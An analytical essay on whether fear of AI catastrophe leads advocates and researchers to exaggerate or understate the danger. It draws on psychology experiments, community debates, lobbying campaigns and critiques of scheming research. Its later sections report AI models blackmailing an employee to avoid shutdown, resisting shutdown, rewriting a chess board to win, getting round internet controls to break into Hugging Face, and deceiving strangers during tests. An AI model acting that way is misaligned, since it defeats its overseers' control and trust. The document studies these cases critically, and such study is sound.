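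In these experiments, participants read political claims that fact-checkers had clearly labelled false. The researchers asked a random half to imagine that the claim could have been true or might become true. This did not reliably affect their ability to tell fact from fiction, but it made them judge the falsehood less harshly and left them less inclined to punish the speaker and more willing to share the claim. The effect was larger when the falsehood suited their politics.

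Warnings about AI are especially open to this kind of excuse because they mostly concern the future. If someone says that a model "escaped from its developers" when it only copied a file during a staged test, a worried listener may know that the statement is false and still excuse it because a later model might escape. Promises about AI's benefits are open to the same excuse. Effron and Helgason give the example of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who lied about what the company's technology could do while describing how it would transform health care in the future.

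Repetition also makes people more tolerant. Participants thought it less unethical to share a headline they knew to be false if they had seen it earlier in the study, apparently because their initial anger had faded. Encouraging people to judge by reason instead of emotion reduced this effect, but did little to reduce the effect of imagination. To counter imagination, Effron and Helgason suggest directing attention to whether a claim is precisely true. For example, a listener could first ask whether the model left its developers' computers, before considering whether AI is dangerous.

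Another project tested whether people would tell a falsehood themselves, which is harder than judging someone else's. Democratic and Republican voters could double a payment by claiming to have guessed a die roll correctly. When the extra money went to someone else, 1,710 participants lied 9 percentage points more often for a member of their own political side than for an opponent. When they kept the extra money themselves, 1,176 participants were as willing to cheat their own side as the other. Loyalty seems to have affected whom people would lie for, but not whom they would cheat for their own gain.

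### Whether larger stakes increase tolerance

None of these experiments varied how much was at stake in the cause. Moral conviction is a poor measure of the stakes, because a person can feel more strongly about cruelty to one dog than about a tax policy that affects millions.

Levine and Schweitzer's *Are liars ethical* (2014) compared altruistic lies with selfish truths, then varied how a lie affected each party. People judged a lie partly by its effect on the person deceived, but its effect on the liar made no difference. They sometimes seemed to care more about benevolence than honesty. This suggests that people might be lenient towards an advocate who exaggerated to save the public she was deceiving. But the benefits in these studies were far smaller than the survival of humanity, and the advocate's listeners could not tell whether her exaggeration had helped them.

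Roese, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?*, asked 1,927 Americans about imagined catastrophes, such as a nuclear attack. People blamed a president more when the researchers described the catastrophe as having nearly happened, especially if they opposed that president. However, the experiments varied how close the catastrophe seemed, and they measured blame, not tolerance of falsehoods.

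The results apply only partly to AI safety researchers. Most of the participants were members of the public judging politicians, and had no expertise to defend and no colleagues who might check their work. A researcher who excuses an exaggerated finding may later waste months building on it. But many researchers have organised their careers around the cause, which could make them more forgiving than an ordinary voter. The experiments make it plausible that allies would let an exaggeration pass, but don't measure how often they do.

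If allies are forgiving, being caught exaggerating hurts an advocate less than the argument about discovery assumed, at least among her own supporters. Opponents might not trust her more for being honest, since participants in the Planned Parenthood study condemned the other side's advocacy even when it was true. Most of the penalty for exaggerating would then come from undecided listeners, such as a senator who has no view on AI yet.

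To test directly whether high stakes lead researchers to exaggerate, an experimenter could show 400 AI researchers the same ambiguous test result and ask each to summarise it for the public. Half, chosen at random, would be told that the model will sort office mail, and the rest that it will run a national power grid. Raters who didn't know which version a researcher had seen would compare each summary with the evidence. If the power-grid group more often wrote that the test had proved the danger, the stakes would be the likely cause. Stronger calls for precautions from that group would not count as exaggeration, because higher stakes can justify them.

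### A dispute about the community's integrity

In November 2025, members of the AI safety community argued on an online forum about whether their community was unusually honest or unusually deceptive. One had written that they were proud to belong to it as long as it kept to high standards of integrity. A prominent member replied that it did not have much integrity to boast of. This critic guessed that outsiders had more reason to guard against deliberate deception from the AI safety community than from a typical university department, start-up, large bureaucracy or religion. Of the groups the critic compared, only AI companies and the US military ranked worse, though the critic later added the current American political right.

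The critic blamed "naive consequentialism", which gives too little weight to rules and to one's own errors. The critic thought that this, combined with intense shared beliefs and an unusual ability to carry out plans, made members dangerous to deal with. The critic conceded that politicians and priests might say more false things, but said they seldom planned in detail how to change a particular person's beliefs.

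The critic's main example was how staff at FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's failed exchange, had dealt with auditors and creditors. The critic also named the heads of other prominent organisations, including AI companies, and accused people of starting projects on dubious premises to attract FTX's money. Another member's post, *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, supports the point about money, recalling that people in those years remarked that anyone could get free money by professing to care about the right causes. But people who only pretend to care about a catastrophe are not being corrupted by its stakes.

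Others in the discussion disagreed strongly. One had been in the community for ten years and could not remember seeing anyone plan in this way. This person worked for an organisation that explains AI risk to policymakers. It worked hard on its message and tested explanations on volunteers, but it also tried to state its real beliefs and uncertainties frankly. Almost every day, the person asked whether some argument against AI, if made about social media, would have seemed a good enough reason to shut it down. The critic replied that most people who plan their messages so carefully drop the commitment to honesty, and suspected that this person had avoided the worst parts of the community.

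Another participant thought self-deception was more common than intentional deception, because people tend to stop questioning a claim once they notice it is useful. The critic agreed that this happens, but thought it happens everywhere and that intentional deception set this community apart.

The ranking rests on one person's impressions of very different groups, and nobody in the discussion had counted deceptions in any of them. It also depends on a broad definition of the community. The critic estimated that about half its members work for AI companies, so the community's rank partly reflects the companies' rank. The critic defended the broad definition on the grounds that a narrower one would let the community take credit for its honest members and disown the rest. That worry is reasonable, but the broad definition also includes Bankman-Fried. Misleading a creditor about a company's finances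 is a serious deception, yet it reveals little about whether researchers exaggerate the danger of AI.

The critic's testimony is useful because the critic has long experience inside the community and no obvious reason to flatter it, but the denial also came from an insider. To test the ranking, investigators could list the organisations in each group before looking at what they had said. They could then draw 500 factual claims at random from each group's publications, remove the names and have independent checkers compare the claims with the evidence cited. To test the explanation, investigators could ask staff beforehand how readily they would accept a lie for a good end, then check whether the more willing staff overstated more.

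### Whether urgency lowers research standards

An April 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher describes a less deliberate danger. The essay begins with Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist who reported in 2004 that his team had cloned a human embryo and derived stem cells from it. In 2005 he reported eleven more cell lines matched to patients with diseases or spinal injuries. That summer he told a television audience that he hoped a paralysed singer would get up and perform again. Investigators later found that the 2004 cells probably came from an unfertilised egg that had begun dividing on its own, and that the team had fabricated the data for all eleven later lines.

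The essayist, whose father walks on crutches, does not think Hwang set out to commit fraud. The essayist suggests that the first paper may have been an honest mistake, and that by 2005 so many patients were relying on Hwang that he could not bring himself to disappoint them. But Hwang also had fame, funding and a possible Nobel Prize to lose, so his case does not show how much he was driven by the wish to save people and how much by ambition.

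The essayist fears that AI safety researchers will give in to a similar pressure, or already have. They might accept code written by an AI model without reading it, or ignore a puzzling result because time is short. They might fail to report a suspicious test run just before a model's release, or leave out complications so that a paper reaches more people. The essayist lists these as temptations and does not document cases, and concludes that standards should rise with the stakes because misleading research will only do harm.

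However, larger stakes don't automatically favour checking, because they raise both the benefit of a check and the value of the time it takes, as in the calculation about lying. Suppose a check takes one week and finds a serious error in one paper out of five. If each faulty paper would waste two weeks for each of ten other teams, a check saves four weeks of work on average. If only two teams would rely on the paper, it saves less than a week and isn't worth the time. The essayist's case is strongest for results that many people will build on, and for tests that decide whether a company releases a model, where one error could do far more harm than the loss of a few weeks' work.

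One reader of the essay gave a more encouraging example. The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. They later found a complication that implied much less damage, and published it. The industry used it against them, but some people who had thought them biased came to respect them more. Further evidence later confirmed that CFCs were harmful. The reader admitted that it is hard to know what would have happened if the chemists had hidden the result.

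Another reader proposed that safety organisations pay $25,000 to anyone who finds a bug that changes the meaning of a published result. Such a scheme could also test the essayist's fear that urgency lowers standards. If it does, outsiders should find more serious bugs in work that a team finished under pressure than in its slower work on similar problems. But haste alone would produce errors in both directions, including tests that miss a real danger. The bugs would suggest that the team had checked alarming results less carefully only if most of them made AI look more dangerous than it is.

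## Why worried people understate the danger

Fear of a catastrophe can also lead people to say too little about it. Suppose a policy adviser thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will take control from humanity, and a 2 percent chance that terrorists will use AI to cause a devastating pandemic. She expects the senator she is about to brief to laugh at talk of an AI takeover, so she discusses only the pandemic, hoping that he will trust her and invite her back.

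Everything she tells him is true, and he passes a law that halves the risk of such a pandemic. He thinks he has halved the danger from AI, but by her figures he has removed one percentage point out of 22.

One member of the AI safety community talked to policy staff while evaluating grants and thought that many of them reasoned like this adviser. They cited bioweapons when arguing for rules on powerful AI systems, and they did consider bioweapons a real danger. But the evaluator guessed that most of them feared a takeover more and thought it was harder to get others to take that risk seriously. Established advocates also worried that clumsy newcomers would make officials associate good policies with unserious people. The evaluator suspected that talking about superintelligence counted as clumsy, which would pressure everyone to sound equally mild. The staff may have been right about how officials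 would react, since they knew Washington far better than the evaluator did.

### The charge that silence is lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture condemned this kind of caution. They wrote that many people in the AI safety community believe a saner world would already have stopped progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They said these people also believe there is a more than 10 percent chance that everyone dies if progress continues.

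Leahy and Alfour said many of these people kept such beliefs private while publicly endorsing responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. A politician who hears only the endorsement will conclude that experts see an acceptable way to continue. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the speaker intends. They called it lying for personal gain because the speakers hoped to gain influence.

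They also argued that each person's silence makes honesty harder for everyone else. When they called for a halt, people told them they were in a minority even within AI safety. Suppose ten advisers privately favour a halt, but nine recommend something milder to stay respectable. The tenth then looks like an extremist, and the nine can point to her isolation as a reason to keep quiet.

Leahy and Alfour thought people should be honest even if honesty seems to increase the chance of doom. Like Yudkowsky, they argued that deception has more unintended consequences than people expect, and they added that junior staff copy leaders and funders. But they applied this reasoning to omissions as well as false statements.

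Several people replied that they did state their views openly. One researcher often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another, who was friendly with many of the groups under attack, called the essay misleading and needlessly adversarial. They thought that well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5 percent, partly by stopping development where necessary. Someone who believes that isn't hiding their view by recommending such policies. A third said they would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, but didn't think it very important for everyone to announce the same view.

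These replies weaken the accusation, because a person can put the risk above 10 percent and still think an immediate halt is the wrong policy. But they don't clear everyone, since people who were hiding their beliefs had little reason to join the discussion. Leahy and Alfour relied mostly on private conversations that nobody else can check.

### Where tact becomes deception

Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying is too broad. One commenter takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't mention it in brief conversations, so people predictably assume the commenter takes none. Nobody would call that a lie, because nobody relies on the commenter for this information. The adviser's silence is more serious because the senator relies on her to tell him what is dangerous, and she knows that what she leaves out could change what he does.

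How far she misleads him depends on what he asked and on what she implies.

| What the adviser says | What the senator will probably conclude | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "I was asked to speak about AI and pandemics," at a hearing on pandemics | Nothing about her other fears | Tact |
| "These are the main dangers from AI," followed only by pandemics | She sees no greater danger | A lie |
| "Some people worry about that," when he asks about a takeover | She is not one of them | Deception without a false statement |
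| "That worries me more than pandemics, but I'd rather not give a number," when he asks about a takeover | She takes it very seriously | Honest reticence |

Defenders of tact often say that policy experts would be candid if someone asked them directly. One commenter disputed this by citing a Senate hearing where a senator asked a prominent expert what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. The expert said he didn't know, called the question very difficult, and described regulations that would help in either case. The commenter believed the expert was far more worried than his answer suggested. Another commenter thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

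An expert who tells a senator "I don't know" may be sincere, since nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. But the phrase can mean that the expert has no opinion, or that their estimate ranges from 5 to 40 percent. In the second case, "I don't know, but one chance in ten wouldn't surprise me" would be just as modest and much more useful to the senator.

### The case for courage

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky helped found, argues that plain speaking is also more effective. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, June 2025), he recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence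 might wipe out humanity and that this could start within three years.

Soares thinks an advocate who seems ashamed of a belief teaches listeners to treat it as shameful. He also cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some officials praised the book in private. Soares reports these refusals himself, which makes his account more credible. Still, seven people are a small sample, and praising a book doesn't commit anyone to its policies.

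His other main example is SB 1047, a California AI bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that Soares's advice was wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law.

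Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz argued that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance said it would entrench the largest technology companies. Soares took this to mean that politicians had never understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction. He thinks they had some reason to be suspicious, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He concedes that he and his friend each interpreted the evidence to fit what they already believed. The book's endorsements later surprised the friend, who still pointed out that bluntness might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

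In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one critic doubted that a stronger bill would have won over anyone, least of all the companies and investors lobbying against it. The critic thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023. He also recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he said hindsight might have distorted his memory. If he remembers correctly, even he expected candour to lose votes in the short term.

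Another researcher agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but found it annoying when people treated contentious claims as obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may not feel free to ask for reasons. The researcher tries to signal which claims are harder to accept. For example, "the AI might want to take our stuff" is harder to believe than "AI is a huge deal".

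Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend to be certain. He thought people got caught up in arguing about whether the risk was 25 or 90 percent and forgot to say that building superintelligence with so little understanding was reckless. But for someone arguing from the 25 percent side, Soares's preferred message would itself be an exaggeration. They said they could not honestly declare that AI development "should stop" without knowing what would replace it. They compared doing so to Iranian leftists confidently calling for the end of the Shah's regime when they had no control over what came next.

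In his essay, Soares partly answers these objections by defining courage by what a speaker says rather than their tone. In the comments, he suggests asking whether the speaker has named the central problem and said how dire they think it is. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent can pass this test by calmly saying so.

### Arguing from a tiny chance

Soares gives an example of cowardly speech that looks like ordinary caution. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial says that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences would be huge. This may be true, and it seems persuasive because listeners don't have to accept a high estimate, but they will naturally assume that the speaker also thinks the chance is very small. If the adviser who puts the chance at 20 percent tells the senator that "even a one-in-a-million chance would be worth preventing", the only figure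 he hears is 200,000 times smaller than her own.

This gives a bad impression of her reasoning as well as her estimate. The senator may think she is making a Pascal's mugging argument, which asks him to act on a tiny chance of an enormous harm. One commenter had often seen critics online describe AI safety as a demand to worry about something very improbable and treat the argument as a trick. The commenter thought people learn to ignore such appeals because they hear them so often from conspiracy theorists, promoters of get-rich-quick schemes and others. An advocate who hides a high estimate to seem reasonable can therefore sound like a crank.

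Arguing from a small probability is honest when the speaker believes the probability is small. Soares suggested that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is tiny, but other commenters knew of educated sceptics who put it at about 1 percent or lower. The adviser could also use the argument honestly if she gave her own estimate first: "I think it's about 20 percent, but even if you think it's 1 percent, we should prepare."

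Vague wording can also understate the danger. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader complained that *AI 2027*'s writers often said in discussions only that AI could "end up taking over". That phrase understates the danger if the speaker expects humans to die, though it would be accurate for someone who fears a takeover but is unsure whether humans would survive it.

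### Testing whether lawmakers will listen

In February 2026, Alfour published a harsher essay about the community's concern for respectability. He said the community had spent a decade finding sophisticated reasons not to tell the public and lawmakers about the risk of extinction. He called this pattern "the Spectre" and attributed it to fear, self-interest and a taste for overly clever plans, not to any one person or group. Because each alternative looked professional, nobody felt they were avoiding the subject.

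Alfour devised a plan for ControlAI, a campaign group, to brief as many lawmakers as possible on extinction and superintelligence. Experts warned him that these topics were too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas considered politically respectable. He reported that in little more than a year, ControlAI had briefed over 150 UK lawmakers and 112 had supported its campaign. He concluded that most lawmakers hadn't heard about the danger, and that persuading them was the easiest step.

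One skeptical commenter counted only 35 of the supporters among the 650 members of the House of Commons, with the rest in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up five supporters at random and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. A parliamentary motion about the harms of chatbots had attracted 33 MPs at around the same time, which suggested that signatures critical of AI were easy to collect. Alfour replied that he was showing only that lawmakers would listen, which the experts had denied. The commenter pointed out that he had also claimed his approach worked better than other people's.

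The wording of the campaign statement supports the commenter's caution, because a lawmaker could sign it without believing that extinction is at all likely. The statement reports that scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction, then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.

The campaign had grown to 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of those supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7 percent of MPs had signed. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says that support became easier to win as existing supporters made introductions and MPs saw trusted colleagues taking part. One would expect this if some lawmakers had kept quiet because they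 thought they were alone.

Results in Canada have been more modest. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports briefing over 135 Canadian lawmakers for ControlAI in just over a year. Over 40 Canadian parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's statement. In Alfour's UK figures, the number of supporters was roughly three-quarters of the number of lawmakers briefed. But the Canadian statement had been public only since June, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be unusually interested.

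Support has also led to more demanding requests. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, but that the government called it the wrong approach. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. In the United States, BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) described growing calls for regulation after two Anthropic researchers spoke openly about extinction.

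The experts who said that politicians could not hear about extinction were therefore wrong, at least by 2026. It is less clear whether blunt warnings lead to better laws than mild warnings do, because nobody has compared the two under similar conditions. ControlAI could learn more by randomly choosing which lawmakers hear first about extinction and which hear first about a milder danger, then comparing what the two groups do over the following year.

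Some evidence suggests that milder messages also fail. An organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, once hoped that people who joined over other issues would come to share the group's fear of extinction. The group got its material into an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, and nobody responded. Its copyright campaigns attracted little attention. After about a year, the organiser decided that everything PauseAI did should centre on extinction.

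ControlAI itself had earlier campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. A critic of Alfour's essay thought the campaign had exaggerated this harm and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and defended its claims about fraud and sexual images made without consent. If the critic was right, the campaign overstated a smaller danger and left out the larger one that motivated it.

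### Commercial reasons to reassure

AI companies have commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Customers want dependable products, and alarming statements can invite regulation. A company may also want to hide from its competitors how fast it is progressing.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its own research with the private report that METR saw. Anthropic publicly said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

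The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a factor of two was also the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", and readers could not tell how close the estimate was to that threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's findings as showing that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

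This sequence fits a commercial motive for understatement but doesn't prove one. The company may have been unsure, and its estimate may have changed between August and November. A company preparing to sell shares also has a reason to advertise rapid progress. Executives who share the belief Zarkesh described, that Anthropic does more good than its competitors, may think a reassuring statement helps both the business and humanity.

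### Playing down what AI can do

People can also understate the danger by understating what AI can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned natural language processing researchers that they were overcorrecting for hype. His main concern was misleading claims that AI systems were less capable than they were.

Many of these claims relied on old evidence. A 2017 study showed that adding distracting sentences to a passage could make programs answer questions about it incorrectly. The best program in the study scored 39 on one such test, but a program from 2019 scored 69. Researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than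 chance, while a newer model scored 96 percent.

Other claims relied on tests that researchers had built from questions a particular model got wrong. A low score on such a test reveals little about the model's general ability. Bowman points out that even a careful human would score zero on a test made up only of questions where that person disagreed with the majority answer.

Bowman recognised that some researchers might play down AI's abilities to discourage companies from using harmful systems, but he thought this could easily backfire. Suppose a researcher tells a company that its program for screening job applicants doesn't understand language. If the company can see that the program works well for its purposes, it has little reason to believe her when she adds, correctly, that the program discriminates against women. Bowman also argued that nobody can prepare for dangerous future systems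 without an accurate picture of present ones.

Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Saying how the model compares with the best available has become more important as progress has sped up. Bowman wrote about upheavals that might take many years or decades, but by October 2026, according to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic judged that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. At that pace, findings about what AI cannot do go out of date twice as quickly.

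Bowman's rule would also help prevent exaggeration. Researchers who study deceptive AI often design tests to provoke alarming behaviour, and a reader who doesn't know this may assume that the model behaved that way unprompted.

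## How AI warnings have fared against the evidence

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but people who worry about AI have also warned about nearer-term harms, such as fake news, computer break-ins and help for terrorists, and some of these warnings can now be compared with events. The best-known cases show where a warning can go wrong, whether in its evidence, its wording or how other people interpret it. They don't show how often such warnings are right, because people remember the ones that proved spectacularly right or wrong.

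### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. The company released a small version but withheld the full one because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It based this fear mostly on how convincing the samples looked. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

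Headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and left out OpenAI's doubt, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two recent graduates of Brown University had already built and published a copy, so the delay can't explain much of the lack of harm.

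OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm for that model, but an early warning of where the technology was heading. By 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had counted more than 1,000 unreliable news sites written largely by AI. Sceptics still cite GPT-2 as the time OpenAI cried wolf, even though OpenAI had stated its uncertainty, which is most of what honest communication requires.

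### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, describes AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027 and exceeding human ability at almost everything by the end of that year. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and some of his colleagues had later medians.

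The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 70 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year, and the median is 2029.

Few readers made this distinction, and many took 2027 as the scenario's prediction. Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. In November 2025 the writers added a note to the website explaining that their medians had been somewhat later. Kokotajlo was by then saying around 2030. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo, whom it called a leading expert, had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, but part of that delay appeared only because the newspaper counted from the year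 in the title.

The writers also graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. More recent evidence fits the scenario better. In the scenario, AI doubles the speed of the leading company's algorithmic progress shortly before January 2027, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since METR looked at performance on well-specified tasks and did not attribute the whole speed-up to AI. Nobody can check the scenario's boldest dates until 2027 is over.

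A title that names one year conveys more certainty about the date than the writers had, which is a mild form of exaggeration. It would be unfair to call them dishonest, because they published their median estimates and corrected themselves in public.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

Researchers who study scheming have made claims about existing AI models. A prominent paper stated in December 2024 that five leading models "all demonstrate in-context scheming capabilities". In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, questioned whether this kind of research could support such claims. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

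A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers, who had raised her like a child, noted down the most impressive moments. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who began as an enthusiast, instead recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was a request for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published.

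Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes. Many people have repeated the story that GPT-4 lied to a gig worker to get help with a test designed to keep out bots. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested using the gig-work site and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that studies often lack a hypothesis or a proper comparison. In one experiment, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of hacking included some unexpected moves that could just have been bad ones. They accept the study's main finding for one model, OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games.

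They also think the field lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a set of problems and shutting down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, but this wouldn't alarm anyone. Their last criticism is that researchers exaggerate their interpretations, especially by using language that credits models with intentions, as in one paper that used forms of "pretending" 137 times.

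Summerfield and colleagues suggest that safety researchers are sincerely worried and may therefore over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour, particularly since a small, tight-knit group writes most of the papers. This is their most relevant point about whether high stakes corrupt honesty, but they offer no measurement of the effect. The group they describe also produced the study whose comparison conditions they single out for praise, and several of the papers they criticise include frank disclaimers. Their criticism of the papers' wording is stronger. They grant that many researchers may privately doubt that current models scheme, but point out that almost all the papers are written as though the models do. If so, the papers convey more certainty than their authors have.

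Summerfield and colleagues say they do not dismiss the possibility that models scheme or that AI might threaten humanity's existence. They consider the objection that, with so much at stake, researchers should count any kind of data as evidence of scheming. They reply that letting the stakes affect how researchers judge evidence encourages groupthink. Heather Douglas would agree that fear of a catastrophe can justify acting on weak evidence but cannot make the evidence stronger.

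### Replies and retellings

One researcher whose experiments the paper criticised welcomed it and accepted much of it, but argued that comparison conditions matter more for some purposes than for others. Without them, researchers can learn almost nothing about how often a model misbehaves, but one clear violation is enough to disprove the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. This is a good defence of such experiments, though it doesn't justify a headline about how models generally behave.

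In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional employee's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him by threatening to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the finding reached headlines and Congress, but most coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. The lead author, Aengus Lynch, said he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risk. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, responded that Anthropic had stated up front in every discussion that the set-up was artificial, and that researchers shouldn't necessarily be blamed for misreadings.

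A team can design a result to shock, disclose exactly how it did so, and still expect the result to spread further than the disclosure. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, told Transformer that many people in AI safety talk about using scary demonstrations to win over policymakers and attract funding. He thought the tactic was valid as long as nobody confuses it with science.

Critics have also overstated the evidence. David Sacks cited the AISI paper as proof that the tests rest on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". The paper says that some of its criticisms don't apply to every study, and it says nothing about the studies being designed to grab headlines.

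Some people who were worried about AI have become less so. The forum post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* says its author might once have given models with today's reasoning skills a more than negligible chance of scheming, but found no sign of it in the reasoning these models write out during ordinary training.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, AISI found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise (*Incident Report*, 2026). The agents had not been told to deceive anyone, but in the worst case one tried to trick a stranger into accepting harmful code. The attempt failed, and AISI found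 no resulting harm.

A year after its researchers had asked for counts instead of anecdotes, AISI published some, along with reasons to treat them with caution. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible in some runs. One agent was responsible for most of the 19 actions AISI recorded. AISI could not tell how far the agents had treated the exercise as fiction, or how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

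The security expert Bruce Schneier read the instructions and concluded that the agents had broken no rules. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he writes that they found loopholes and "behaved like a genie". His objection to the word "rogue" is fair, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because few people asking for help with a puzzle would think to forbid deceiving strangers.

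METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, investigated the OpenAI incident without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were mostly trying to cheat on a test.

How far these incidents vindicate the earlier papers depends on what scheming means. Some researchers use the word for any covert action against a model's operators, such as disabling a monitor. Others reserve it for a model that behaves well in training to protect its own long-term goals. The incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes break out of intended limits to complete a task, even without a scenario written to provoke them, but weak evidence that models have hidden long-term goals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause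 investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

Even if later models do everything the early papers warned about, that will not make the evidence in those papers any stronger. Readers should still ask for better evidence before they trust the next warning.

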